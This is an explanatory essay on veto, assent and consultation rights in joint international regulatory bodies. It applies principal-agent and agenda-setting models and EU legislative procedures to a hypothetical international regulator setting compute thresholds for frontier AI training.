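# Veto and consultation rights in joint international regulation, from EU law to frontier AI

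## What states keep when they hand a decision to a joint body

Veto and consultation rights are powers that governments keep over decisions they have handed to a joint body, an institution that several states set up to make or prepare decisions affecting them all. A consultation right lets a government insist that the body hear it before deciding, while a veto lets it stop a decision even when every other member wants it. Many arrangements fall between the two, and they are found wherever states regulate together, including in the European Union, shipping, public health and arms inspection.

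Artificial intelligence may be the next field in which states hand decisions to a joint body. In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body that would set containment standards for the whole AI industry and publish a register of serious safety incidents, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). The body is still only a proposal, and Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists the power to enforce AI rules among the unsettled matters. Any government considering joining would want to know what it could do if the body made a decision it disliked.

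### Why governments delegate, and what they fear

Delegation means giving a decision, or part of one, to a body that acts on the states' behalf. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, used data from the United Nations Treaty Series and found delegation of some kind in almost half of all international agreements, most often for settling disputes.

States hand decisions to joint bodies partly for expertise. A body that does the same task repeatedly builds up knowledge that no single member has. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, point to the World Health Organization, which draws on what many states know when it plans for epidemics. States also delegate for speed, since a body that can fill gaps in a treaty saves governments from renegotiating whenever circumstances change. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*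 (2025) argues that AI regulators should likewise have the power to revise their rules quickly because the technology moves fast.

Delegation can also make a government's commitment credible. A government with a large AI industry has reason to go easy on its own companies, and other governments know it. They will have more trust in its promise to regulate if someone else does the regulating. Pollack (1999) makes the general point in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam* that a genuinely independent regulator has little incentive to be lenient with the firms of any one member state.

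The same independence worries governments, because the body's staff may come to want something that the states do not. If the body then shifts policy away from the states' preferences and towards its own, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy*, call this slippage. States can respond by cutting the budget, replacing officials or rewriting the mandate. Pollack points out that these responses usually require a vote, so a body that keeps enough members content can drift some way before the others can stop it. Every member government has to agree to rewrite the mandate of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A right that a state can use before a decision takes effect is therefore usually more useful than a right to punish the body afterwards.

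Governments also fear one another, since a group that decides by majority can impose a rule on the minority. Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate less as their preferences diverge, but Koremenos found that they hand authority to outside bodies more often when the parties are numerous and diverse. The two claims may be compatible, because much of the outside delegation in her data goes to courts and arbitrators, and states that disagree have more use for a body that settles disputes than for one that makes common rules. Some governments avoid the problem by meeting in informal organisations, whose design limits how much authority the members can hand over, according to *Informal organizations over time* (2024).

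### Delegation and pooling

A state that joins a joint body faces two separate risks: officials may drift from what it wants, and other states may outvote it. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) argues that these risks come from different kinds of authority. In the paper's terms, delegation is a grant of authority to an independent body, so the state accepts that officials who do not answer to it alone will draft or make the rules. Pooling is joint decision-making among the states themselves in which each gives up its ability to block, so a state can lose a vote and still have to comply.

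Hooghe and Marks scored 72 international organisations on pooling and delegation as of 2010 and found almost no correlation between the two (0.02). The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, pools a great deal and delegates little. Its members take most decisions by simple majority, and its staff of about 300 mainly provides secretarial support. The Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, does the opposite. Its secretariat drafts legislation and can take members to court, but every member keeps a veto over final decisions.

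Organisations with many members tend to delegate more and pool more. Those that cover a broad range of policies delegate more but pool less, which Hooghe and Marks attribute to the greater chance that some decision will cause trouble at home. All else equal, an organisation of three to six states typically requires unanimity for everything. On this pattern, an AI regulator founded by a handful of leading states would probably start with a veto for every member, and a nearly global one would probably have some majority voting. The pattern is a loose guide, because the statistical model accounts for about 65% of the variation in pooling but only 24% of the variation in delegation, and it covers only formal rules.

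Bradley and Kelley instead count pooling as a form of delegation, arguing that even a state with a seat on a council has authorised the council to act over its objection. Separating pooling from delegation is more useful here because the remedies differ. A state wants a chance to review the work of officials who may drift from their mandate, but it wants a veto or a way out when a hostile majority can outvote it.

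### Frontier AI, FLOP, thresholds and licences

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers make such a model in a training run, a very long computation in which the model learns from data. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies were then capable of frontier training runs, and each managed one or two a year.

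A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single piece of computer arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Regulators count the FLOP used to train a model as a rough guide to what the model may be able to do. The totals are very large. For example, 10²⁵ FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties or bans apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls a threshold a simple decision rule, in which a regulator compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and scrutinises whoever exceeds it more closely. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) separates strict thresholds, above which an activity is illegal, from regulated ones, above which it requires a licence or monitoring. *Beyond Training*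 (2026) points out that existing thresholds ignore the computation used to run a model after training, although more of it can also make a model more capable.

A licence is permission required before an activity such as a training run or a release. Governments already license some of the inputs to AI. Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* describes a US rule requiring exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips and servers to any data centre that may provide computing power to Chinese companies.

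### Five rights, from the weakest to the strongest

Suppose thirty states run a joint body, and companies in those states need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The body's secretariat, its permanent staff, wants to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. One large state, home to several AI companies, opposes this. Seven other states do too, twelve support the change, and ten do not care enough to act.

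| Right | What its holder can do | Can the large state stop the cut alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Learn of the plan and the reasons for it | No |
| Consultation | Put its case before the body decides | No |
| Objection within a deadline | Stop the decision by acting in time; silence lets it stand | Only if one objection is enough |
| Assent | Approve or reject a finished text that cannot take effect without approval | Only if its own approval is indispensable |
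| Individual veto | Stop a decision that the others want | Yes |

A right to information gives the large state the draft and perhaps the secretariat's evidence. The state has no formal chance to argue, but it gains time. It can warn its companies, which may hurry to start a big run under the old rules, and it can lobby the ten indifferent states. It can also apply pressure outside the procedure by withholding money or leaving, as Bradley and Kelley mention. The United States withheld its UN dues in the 1990s to press for reform, and in 2005 it withdrew from a protocol on settling disputes about consular relations.

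Consultation obliges the body to listen. The large state can submit its own estimates of the risk, suggest 3 × 10²⁵ as a compromise, or ask for an exemption for university research. The body may then disregard all of it, though a good argument may win over some undecided states. Pollack describes a real example, the EU's consultation procedure, in which the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, must hear the European Parliament but has no legal duty to take its amendments into account.

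If the new threshold instead takes effect after 90 days unless ten states object, the cut goes through even when the large state and its seven allies all object, because the silence of the other ten states counts as consent. To block it, the large state would have to persuade two of those ten to object. The International Maritime Organization has routinely used a procedure of this type since 1972, as Hooghe and Marks note. Its membership had grown, and collecting ratifications from two thirds of the members had become too difficult.

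A right to object is close to a veto if a single objection stops the change for everybody, but it is an opt-out if an objection only exempts the state that makes it. With an opt-out, the large state would keep the 10²⁶ threshold for its own companies, and the cut would miss many of the developers that had worried the secretariat.

Under an assent right, silence counts against a proposal instead of for it. Suppose the new threshold needs the approval of twenty states. Twelve approve, eight refuse and ten never decide, so the threshold stays at 10²⁶. The states' preferences are the same as in the last example, but this time the large state wins almost without campaigning. If the rules also require the large state's own approval, its assent right is hard to distinguish from a veto. However, states exercise an assent right late, on a finished text, so a state that would accept 3 × 10²⁵ has to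 choose between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

With an individual veto, the large state can block the cut alone, even if all twenty-nine others want it. Threatening a veto may be more useful than casting one, since the state can offer to accept a milder cut in return for an exemption. But a veto can only block decisions, so the large state cannot use it to raise the threshold. Bradley and Kelley observe that even states with a veto may be unable to control a body when they need its approval, as with the UN Security Council and some uses of military force. If the joint body had to approve each training run unanimously, the large state's veto would not help its own companies get approval, and any of the other twenty-nine states could block their runs.

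### Who proposes, who amends, how long, and what happens otherwise

The same right can give a state a lot of influence under one procedure and very little under another. Much of the difference comes from proposal power, the right to write the text that the others vote on. States often give this power to a single actor. Pollack explains that they do so because, if every member could make proposals under majority voting, the losers of each vote would make a new proposal and the voting might never end.

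Whoever has the sole right to make proposals can gain a lot from it. Suppose the thirty states in the example instead vote by simple majority, only the secretariat may propose, and nobody may amend. The secretariat prefers a threshold of 10²⁴. The state whose vote decides the majority prefers 10²⁵ and judges every threshold by how many powers of ten separate it from that figure. Because the current threshold of 10²⁶ is one power of ten too high for this state, it will accept anything down to about 10²⁴, which is one too low. The secretariat can therefore get the threshold it prefers, even though the deciding state would have preferred a higher one.

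The natural defence is the power to amend. If the members could change the text as easily as adopt it, the deciding state could write in 10²⁵, and the secretariat's advantage would shrink or vanish. Pollack's account of the EU rules in 1999 describes both situations. The Council could amend the Commission's proposals only by unanimity. Where adopting a law also required unanimity, any government could veto it, and the power to propose gave the Commission little or no advantage. Where a qualified majority (one set above half) could adopt the law, the Commission only had to find a text that majority would accept.

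A deadline limits how long a state can use its right. Ninety days may be too short for a government that has to consult its ministries, companies and parliament. But if the body must wait to hear from the large state and there is no deadline, the state can stall the cut by withholding its opinion. A deadline can also weaken a power to block. In Intelsat, an international organisation for satellite communications, an important decision at first needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total, which meant some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, and the Americans no longer needed European support. The figures come from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough note that relies partly on conversations with language models, so they warrant some caution.

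The default outcome is what applies if the joint body reaches no decision. In the example so far, the threshold has stayed at 10²⁶ when the body failed to decide, which suits the large state. If the threshold instead lapses at the end of the year without a new decision, the large state can wait while the supporters of regulation look for concessions to offer. If the default is a halt to all training above 10²⁵ until the states agree, the large state's veto can only prolong the halt.

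The default also determines how far below the deciding state's preferred threshold a proposer can go. If the state prefers a threshold of 10 to the power *m* and the default is 10 to the power *d*, with *d* at least as high as *m*, the lowest threshold the state will accept is 10 to the power 2*m* − *d*. When *m* is 25, the secretariat can go down to 10²⁴ if the default is 10²⁶, and to 10²³ if the default is 10²⁷. If the default is 10²⁵, the secretariat cannot move the threshold at all.

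Evidence for this comes from Oregon school districts, where the bargaining problem has the same form as it does among states. Before 1987, when voters in a district rejected a proposed budget, the fallback was often zero or very low spending. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's amount. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply limited the districts' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

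A favourable default may protect a state less when the proposer can try again. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a proposer who makes a series of offers, each tailored to the policy left in place by the last vote. She gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial default, even though the voters are sophisticated and she cannot commit to her offers in advance. The result depends on a condition about preferences that holds when there are many possible policies, so it probably matters more for a body that bundles thresholds with exemptions, fees and inspections than for a vote on one number. A large state that bargained hard for a friendly default could still lose most of the default's value if a secretariat could keep proposing new packages.

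## When a government should delegate, consult or keep a veto

In the threshold example, all thirty states knew which threshold they wanted. Real governments often do not know, and the expert body that could advise them may want a stricter rule than they would choose with the same information. A government then has to decide how far to trust the body.

Economists study this problem with models of a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who is better informed. Most of these models are about firms or legislatures. When a government deals with a joint body, it is the principal and the body is the agent.

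### The cost of delegating

Suppose the right threshold, from the government's point of view, lies somewhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and only the body knows where. Let θ (theta) stand for what the body knows, on a scale from 0 to 1. The facts justify a threshold of 10²⁶ if θ is 0, 10²⁵ if it is 0.5, and 10²⁴ if it is 1. The government considers every value of θ equally likely (a uniform distribution).

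Let *a* stand for the strictness of the rule that takes effect, on the same scale. The government wants *a* to equal θ. The body wants it to equal θ + *b*, where *b*, the body's bias, measures how far its preferences diverge from the government's. With a bias of 0.1, the body wants a threshold about 1.6 times lower than the government would want on the same facts. The government's loss is (*a* − θ)², so doubling the gap between *a* and θ quadruples the loss. The body's loss is (*a* − θ − *b*)². Both sides know *b*.

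A government that delegates always gets a rule that is too strict by *b*, so it loses *b*². If it ignores the body, its best guess is the midpoint, 0.5, and its loss averages 1/12, or about 0.083. Delegating is therefore better than guessing when *b* is below the square root of 1/12, or about 0.289. In the threshold example, the government should delegate rather than guess unless its preferred threshold is more than about 3.8 times the body's.

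### Why consultation loses information

In consultation, the government asks the body for θ and then sets the rule itself, hoping to get the body's knowledge without its bias. But the body's advice is cheap talk, meaning that the body loses nothing by giving it and the government cannot check it. If the government believed any number it heard, the body would report θ + *b*. A government that expected this would subtract *b*, and a body that expected the subtraction would add more.

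Crawford and Sobel (1982) concluded in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the body reveals only which of several intervals contains θ. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof but supplied a correct one, so the theorem stands.

With a bias of 0.1, for example, the body can credibly say only whether θ is below or above 0.3. The government responds with the middle of the interval, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". When θ is exactly 0.3, the body wants a strictness of 0.4, halfway between the two responses, so it does not care which message it sends. It prefers to say "below" at lower values and "above" at higher ones, so it has no reason to lie. If the boundary were 0.5, the body would sometimes lie. The government would respond with 0.25 or 0.75, and a body that found a θ of 0.45 would say "above",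 because it wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.75.

The general formula follows from the same reasoning, as Jain and Roy (2026) show in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*. If the body can send *N* different messages, each interval has to be 4*b* longer than the one below it. The lengths add up to 1, so the shortest interval has length 1/*N* − 2*b*(*N* − 1). This is positive only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1, and the largest whole number *N* that meets the condition is the most messages the body can credibly use. Within an interval of length *L* the government's average loss is *L*²/12. Averaging over all the intervals gives

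1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The term 1/(12*N*²) is what the government would lose with *N* intervals of equal length. The rest is the extra loss because the intervals are unequal.

| Bias *b* | Threshold the body wants, compared with the government's | Messages *N* | Loss from delegating | Loss from consulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 times lower | 2 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 times lower | 2 | 0.040 | 0.061 |
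| 0.3 | 4 times lower | 1 | 0.090 | 0.083 |

The government should delegate when the body's bias is 0.1 or 0.2. At 0.3 it should keep the decision, but consulting the body does not help, because two messages would require 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.3 to be below 1, and it is 1.2. With only one message, the government learns nothing from the body and has to guess.

In this model, whenever the body's advice would be informative, the government does better to let the body decide. Delegating gives the government a loss of *b*². Consultation with two messages gives a loss of *b*² + 1/48, and with three or more the formula multiplies *b*² by more than 1 and then adds a positive term. The gap is largest in relative terms when the two sides nearly agree. At a bias of 0.01, the body can send seven messages, yet the loss from consultation is still 0.0033, about 33 times the loss from delegating.

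*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds more generally that a principal should prefer delegation to consultation unless the conflict is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Governments that build up their own expertise on AI therefore have less reason to delegate. If the government's experts narrowed the range of plausible thresholds from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10, it should stop delegating once the body wanted a threshold about 1.9 times lower than the government did, instead of 3.8 times lower.

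### Can consultation do better than the theory predicts?

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory studies in which people often reveal more than this equilibrium allows. It also reports an experiment with eight language models in the adviser's role. The models mostly stated the true value plus their own bias, so a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it. On a scale from 0 (the messages carry no information) to 1 (they reveal everything), the models' pooled score at a bias of 0.12 was 0.82, compared with 0.18 in theory. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made little difference.

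If a body's officials behaved like this, the government would lose almost nothing under consultation and would do better than under delegation. I would not count on officials behaving this way, but the direction of the laboratory evidence suggests that the table's consultation column is too pessimistic.

 Officials, unlike the models, have careers and budgets that depend on what the government decides.

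A neutral mediator, who hears the body and then recommends a rule, can also help. Jain and Roy report that with an ideally designed mediator, the government's loss is *b*(1 − *b*)/3 for any bias *b* up to one half. At a bias of 0.3 the loss is 0.070, lower than either figure in the table. Delegation is still better whenever the bias is below 0.25.

What a government publishes before consulting an expert body can also affect how much it learns from the advice. Jain and Roy study a principal who can commission a public forecast, which may widen the principal's conflict with the expert. In their main example, full publication lets the expert make five distinctions after one forecast and none after the other. A deliberately blurred forecast allows four or two, and cuts the principal's loss by about 6%. An alarming public forecast about AI capabilities could similarly reduce what a government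 learns from a cautious body, if it made the body want much stricter rules than the government did.

### When a veto helps

With a veto, the body proposes a rule and the government chooses between that rule and a default. Legislatures often use this arrangement. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov 2005) gives the example of the British parliament, which must explicitly approve some delegated legislation, while other rules become law unless parliament rejects them within 40 days.

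Dessein finds that keeping a veto over a delegated decision typically makes the principal, here the government, worse off unless its conflict with the body it delegates to is extreme. The government can always decline to use the veto, but the body changes its proposals when it expects the government to reject some of them.

With a bias of 0.1 and a default of 0.5, a body that finds θ to be 0.55 would set the strictness at 0.65 under full delegation. If it proposed 0.65 under a veto, a government that took the proposal as honest would infer a θ of 0.55 and reject it, because the default is only 0.05 from θ. The body would do better to propose 0.72, because the government would then infer a θ of 0.62 and accept, since the default would seem to be off by 0.12 and the proposal by only 0.10. But a government that understands this can no longer assume that a proposal of 0.72 means θ is 0.62. Although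 each rejection would be sensible on its own, the prospect of rejection deprives the government of information it would have had under delegation.

In Mylovanov's restatement of Dessein's result for this kind of model, delegation beats a veto when the bias is at most a third of the distance between the default and 1. That limit is 0.33 for a default of 0 and 0.17 for a default of 0.5. Above the limit, the veto does better if the principal is not too risk-averse. Hu and Lei (2024), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, note that Lubensky and Schmidbauer later strengthened the case for delegation by working out the most informative way to play the veto game.

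Mylovanov lets the government choose the default, which reverses the result Dessein found with a fixed default. The best default for the government is 1 − *b*, or 0.9 when the bias is 0.1. The body then proposes the rule it wants, θ + *b*, up to a maximum of 0.9. The government accepts any proposal below 0.9 because it is closer to what the government wants than the default is. If the body proposes more than 0.9, the government rejects the proposal and 0.9 applies.

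This default works because it is so strict. A government that rejects a proposal of 0.65 ends up with 0.9, so it has no reason to use the veto to correct the body's ordinary bias. The body knows this and can propose honestly. The veto stops only the most extreme rules, where the body's bias would push strictness furthest beyond anything the facts could justify.

The government's loss under the veto is *b*² − 4*b*³/3, which is 0.009 at a bias of 0.1, 0.029 at 0.2 and 0.054 at 0.3. The veto is only slightly better than delegation when the two sides nearly agree, but at a bias of 0.3 the government loses much less than it would by delegating (0.090) or guessing (0.083). Mylovanov proves a broader result, which he calls the Veto-Power Principle. Under a condition on preferences, a veto with the right default can reproduce any outcome the principal could get without payments or deliberate randomness.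 The condition fails if the body is stricter than the government when the risk is low and laxer when it is high, as a body that always prefers middling rules would be.

Governments may find the required default hard to accept. In the threshold example, a strictness of 0.9 means a threshold of about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A government that feared excessive regulation would have to agree that, whenever it rejected a proposal, a rule far stricter than the current 10²⁶ threshold would apply. States usually bargain for a default that keeps the status quo. The default also has to become more extreme as the bias shrinks. Legislatures do sometimes design defaults carefully, though. The US homeland security budget for 2006 provided $340 million for a system to track foreign visitors, but the agency could not spend $160 million of it until congressional committees approved a plan.

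### When some proposals should never go ahead

Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, disagrees with Dessein even without a specially chosen default. In his model, a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict if the veto leads the agent to drop low-quality proposals it would otherwise carry out, and if such proposals are common enough. His examples include the Oregon school budget votes.

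An invented licensing case shows why the share of bad applications matters. Suppose the body receives ten applications and would grant them all. Each good licence is worth 1 to the government and each bad one −2. A veto would make the body drop all the bad applications, but would also block three good ones by mistake. If four of the ten are bad, the government gets 6 − 8 = −2 by delegating and 6 − 3 = 3 with a veto. If only one is bad, it gets 9 − 2 = 7 by delegating and 9 − 3 = 6 with a veto.

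The best arrangement also depends on who pays for the decision. *Countervailing Conflicts of Interest in Delegation Games* (Chiba and Leong, 2023) compares delegation, a veto and consultation when the choice is between two projects and doing nothing. If the agent bears none of the cost, it always picks a project, even one too expensive for the principal, and full delegation is never the best arrangement. The paper's example is an outside adviser who recommends that a city build a bridge or a pool. An international secretariat could be in a similar position if its member states bore the cost of the rules it made.

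Dessein and Marino therefore describe different decisions. In Dessein's model, the body chooses a point on a scale, and the government mainly needs to know where on it the facts lie. This fits setting a threshold fairly well. Marino's model better fits a yes-or-no decision on a licence, because the government may gain more from stopping bad applications than it loses in information.

### The proposer's side

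The proposer also has to guess what the vetoer will accept. In the model in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021), the default (the status quo) is 0, the proposer wants 1, and only the vetoer knows its preferred rule, *v*. If the proposer knew *v*, it could use the default, as described earlier, to get any rule up to twice *v*.

Without that knowledge, the proposer may do better by offering a menu of rules. Suppose every *v* from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the proposer's loss is again the square of the rule's distance from its ideal. Its best single proposal is 2/3, which the government rejects a third of the time, and its average loss is about 0.41. If the proposer lets the government pick any rule between 0 and 1, the government picks its own ideal, *v*, and has no reason to veto, and the proposer's average loss falls to 0.33.

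Kartik and colleagues show that offering the whole range is best if higher values of *v* are no more likely than lower ones, or if the proposer is risk-averse enough. A take-it-or-leave-it offer can be best if the proposer cares only about the average outcome and higher values are more likely.

Kartik and colleagues also find that a vetoer who probably agrees with the proposer gets a narrower menu, because the proposer worries less about a veto. In most work on delegation, by contrast, a principal gives more freedom to an agent who shares its preferences. A government with a veto over AI rules would thus have a reason to seem more reluctant than it is.

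### Several governments

All these models have one principal. In a joint body, a government that refuses to delegate cannot set the common rule alone, because the other governments also have votes.

Suppose the governments decide without the body's knowledge, and the majority wants a rule stricter than one government's ideal by *g*. The majority chooses 0.5 + *g*, and the outvoted government loses 1/12 + *g*² on average. If *g* is 0.2, it loses 0.123, so it should prefer delegation as long as the body's bias is below 0.35. The limit would be 0.289 if it could decide alone, so a state that expects to lose votes can rationally accept a more biased body than it otherwise would.

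Vetoes also become a greater obstacle as more governments hold them. In the example with a single proposal of 2/3, one government accepts two times in three. If three governments each hold a veto and their preferences are independent, all three accept only about 30% of the time. The proposer can lower its offer, but it cannot let each government choose from a menu if all of them must follow the same rule. Opt-outs would make that possible, but the governments would no longer share a common standard.

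A group may also choose how it reaches decisions. Dessein (2007), in *Why a Group Needs a Leader*, finds that committees often decide better when one member has the final say than when they vote by majority, because members spend less time on self-serving discussion. Few states would accept another state as leader. Spatial models of EU lawmaking deal with several voters more directly, and theories of two-level games do not assume that each government has a single preference.

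### Decisions that cannot be undone

Under quadratic losses, a rule that is too strict is as bad as one that is too lax by the same amount. This assumption fits poorly for decisions such as whether to let a developer publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Nobody can recall the copies after publication, but a government that refuses can still approve the release later.

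Suppose a rule that is too lax causes four times the loss of one that is equally far on the strict side. A government that has to guess now chooses 2/3 instead of 0.5, and its average loss rises from 0.083 to 0.148. It should prefer delegating to a body that is too strict if the bias is below 0.38, but to one that is too lax only if the bias is below 0.19. When mistakes are hard to reverse, a government should consider the direction of the body's bias as well as its size.

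The models also leave out the value of waiting. In most of them the body advises or proposes once and the government acts once, so neither side learns anything new before the decision. A government that expected much better evidence next year might reasonably keep a veto over irreversible steps, even where delegation is the better choice under the formulas.

### Weak commitment

The results on delegation and vetoes depend on the government keeping its word. The loss from delegation is only *b*² if the government leaves the body's decision alone. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) points out that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so delegation inside an organisation is only informal. A single state can similarly ignore a joint body or leave it. But a group of states may be better at keeping its word than one boss, because no member can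 change the body's mandate for the others when every change needs everyone's agreement.

Mylovanov's veto requires the government to commit to a default in advance and to give up almost every other way of changing the body's decision. If the government could also replace a proposal of 0.65 with 0.6, it would do so whenever it inferred that θ was 0.55. The body would expect this and stop proposing honestly.

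Some vetoes require even more of the government. Hu and Lei describe an adviser who always prefers an aggressive policy to a mild one, and either to no change. Each policy suits one of two equally likely situations. The right policy is worth 1 to the government, the wrong one −3, and no change 0. The government can get honest advice by promising to accept every mild proposal and to reject half of the aggressive ones at random, which gives it 0.75 on average. But when the adviser proposes the aggressive policy, the government knows that it is the right one and still has to reject it half the time to keep its promise. A government answerable to voters would find that hard to defend.

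Weaker promises can still help. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, study a principal who keeps the final decision and can commit only to ruling out some options in advance. This alone improves the agent's advice, and works best when the remaining options favour what the agent wants. States could similarly agree on a short list of permitted thresholds before asking the body which one to use.

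Without commitment, a body may also time its proposals strategically. *The Art of Waiting* (Mallick and Teoman, 2023) shows that an agent has a reason to hold back projects the principal favours so that the principal approves one the agent prefers. The principal can still do well in the model. A secretariat could likewise delay proposing a moderate threshold in the hope that impatient governments would accept a strict one.

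Repeated dealings can partly replace formal promises. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), an adviser and a decision-maker interact repeatedly and can renegotiate their agreement at any time, so it must be one they would both still keep. The adviser tells the truth, and in return the decision-maker moves at most halfway towards what the adviser wants. The decision-maker then loses no more than *b*²/4, a quarter of the loss from delegating. At a bias of 0.3 that is about 0.023, less than the loss under any of the other arrangements. Consultation may therefore work well for a threshold that governments review every year, but it is less promising for a decision they expect to make only once, since neither side can respond later if the other breaks the bargain.

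## How EU governments share or keep lawmaking power

The European Union has decades of experience with consultation rights, assent rights and vetoes. The Commission drafts EU laws. The Council of national ministers and the directly elected European Parliament then consider the draft under one of three main procedures. The procedure determines whether the governments can ignore the Parliament, and the Council's voting rule determines whether they can outvote one another.

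### How the Council votes

Most Council decisions require a qualified majority of 55% of member states, currently 15 of 27, representing 65% of the EU's population. The required share of states rises to 72% for acts that the Commission has not proposed (Poptcheva and Devaney, 2014), which is now 20 states. An abstention counts as a vote against, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*.

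Any thirteen states can block a Commission proposal, since that leaves only fourteen to support it. A smaller group can block if it includes at least four states and represents more than 35% of the population. Poptcheva and Devaney explain that the four-state minimum keeps a few large states from stopping proposals together. Germany, France and Italy have almost half of the EU's population, yet they lose if the other 24 states vote in favour. They can block if any fourth state joins them, even one as small as Malta.

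Governments that fall short of a blocking minority can still delay a Council vote. According to CVCE, a research centre on European integration, they can do this if they reach 55% of either the population or the number of states needed to block. The population threshold is about 19% of the EU total. The vote can be postponed only for a reasonable time, while the Council looks for a solution.

Ministers rarely vote formally. Tsebelis and Garrett, in *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union*, cite an account in which the chair informally checks for a qualified majority and then treats the matter as settled unless someone objects. The possibility of a vote still gives a government that knows it would lose a reason to settle for concessions.

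### Consultation, consent and codecision

Under consultation, the Commission proposes a law and the Parliament gives an opinion, usually as amendments passed by a simple majority. The Commission can include these amendments in a revised proposal or leave them out. The Council then usually needs a qualified majority to adopt the Commission's text, but unanimity to change it. There is only one reading and no time limit (Kardasheva 2009, *Legislative Package Deals in EU Decision-Making*). If the Council cannot agree to adopt or change the proposal, the existing law stays in force.

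The unanimity rule gives the Parliament some indirect influence. Once the Commission accepts one of the Parliament's amendments, the amendment becomes part of the proposal, and a single government can stop the others from removing it.

Under the consent procedure, called assent before 2009, the European Parliament can approve or reject a proposal but cannot amend it. The procedure applies to many international agreements, the admission of new member states and the EU's long-term budget. The last two also require unanimity in the Council and the votes of more than half of all members of the Parliament.

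Kardasheva found that only a small fraction of proposals between 1999 and 2004 used the consent procedure, but some consent votes have had large effects. In February 2010 the Parliament rejected an agreement that gave US investigators access to data on European bank transfers. The negotiators then added a check by Europol, the EU's police agency, on each American request, and the Parliament approved the new version in July. The Parliament can therefore influence a text that it can only accept or reject, if the negotiators are willing to try again.

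Codecision, officially called the ordinary legislative procedure since 2009, has up to three readings. In the first, the Parliament adopts its position by a simple majority, without a time limit. If the Council accepts that position, it becomes law. Otherwise the Council adopts its own version and sends it back to the Parliament.

In the second reading, the Parliament has three months, or four with an extension, to respond to the Council's version. If it approves that version or does nothing, the version becomes law. The Parliament needs an absolute majority to reject or amend it, and a rejection ends the procedure. If the Parliament amends the text, the Council has three or four months to accept all the amendments, and it needs unanimity for any that the Commission opposes.

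If the Council does not accept all of the Parliament's amendments, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from the two institutions has six to eight weeks to agree on a joint text. The Commission attends but cannot vote, and the Council no longer needs unanimity to depart from the Commission's proposal. A qualified majority in the Council and a simple majority in the Parliament must then approve the joint text. If either institution does not approve it, the proposal fails.

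The Parliament rarely uses this power fully. Kardasheva lists seven rejections between 1994 and 2006, including two of laws on port services. Most bargaining happens earlier. Negotiators from the three institutions met informally to seek a compromise on about three quarters of the codecision proposals that the Parliament amended between 1999 and 2007.

### A seven-state example

Suppose seven states are deciding how strict a common standard should be. Their ideal points are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and each state judges an outcome only by its distance from the state's own ideal point. The status quo is 0, and a qualified majority requires five votes. The Commission wants 10 and the Parliament wants 2.

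Under consultation, the Commission needs five votes, and the easiest to win are those of states 3 to 7. State 3 is the hardest of these to satisfy. Its ideal point is three steps above the status quo, so it will accept anything up to 6, which is three steps above its ideal point. The Commission therefore proposes 6. The Council cannot amend the proposal, because state 7 opposes any reduction and the other six oppose any increase. The Parliament can say that it prefers 2, but its opinion is not binding.

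Under codecision, the Parliament must agree too. The status quo is two steps from the Parliament's ideal point of 2, so it rejects anything above 4. The result will probably be lower than 4, because state 3 has the least to lose if the talks fail, which makes it the strongest bargainer among the five states whose votes the Council needs. Tsebelis and Garrett expect the two institutions to settle in conciliation at 2.5, halfway between the Parliament's ideal point and state 3's ideal point of 3.

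If the Council must be unanimous under consultation, state 1 sets the limit. Its preferred policy is one step from the status quo, so it accepts at most 2, and the Commission proposes 2. The Commission may not get even that, because the ministers need unanimity both to adopt a text and to change it. State 1 can refuse to vote for anything above 1 and wait for the others to rewrite the proposal.

The table shows how far each state ends up from its ideal point.

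| State's ideal point | Consultation, five votes (outcome 6) | Codecision (outcome 2.5) | Consultation, unanimity (outcome 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
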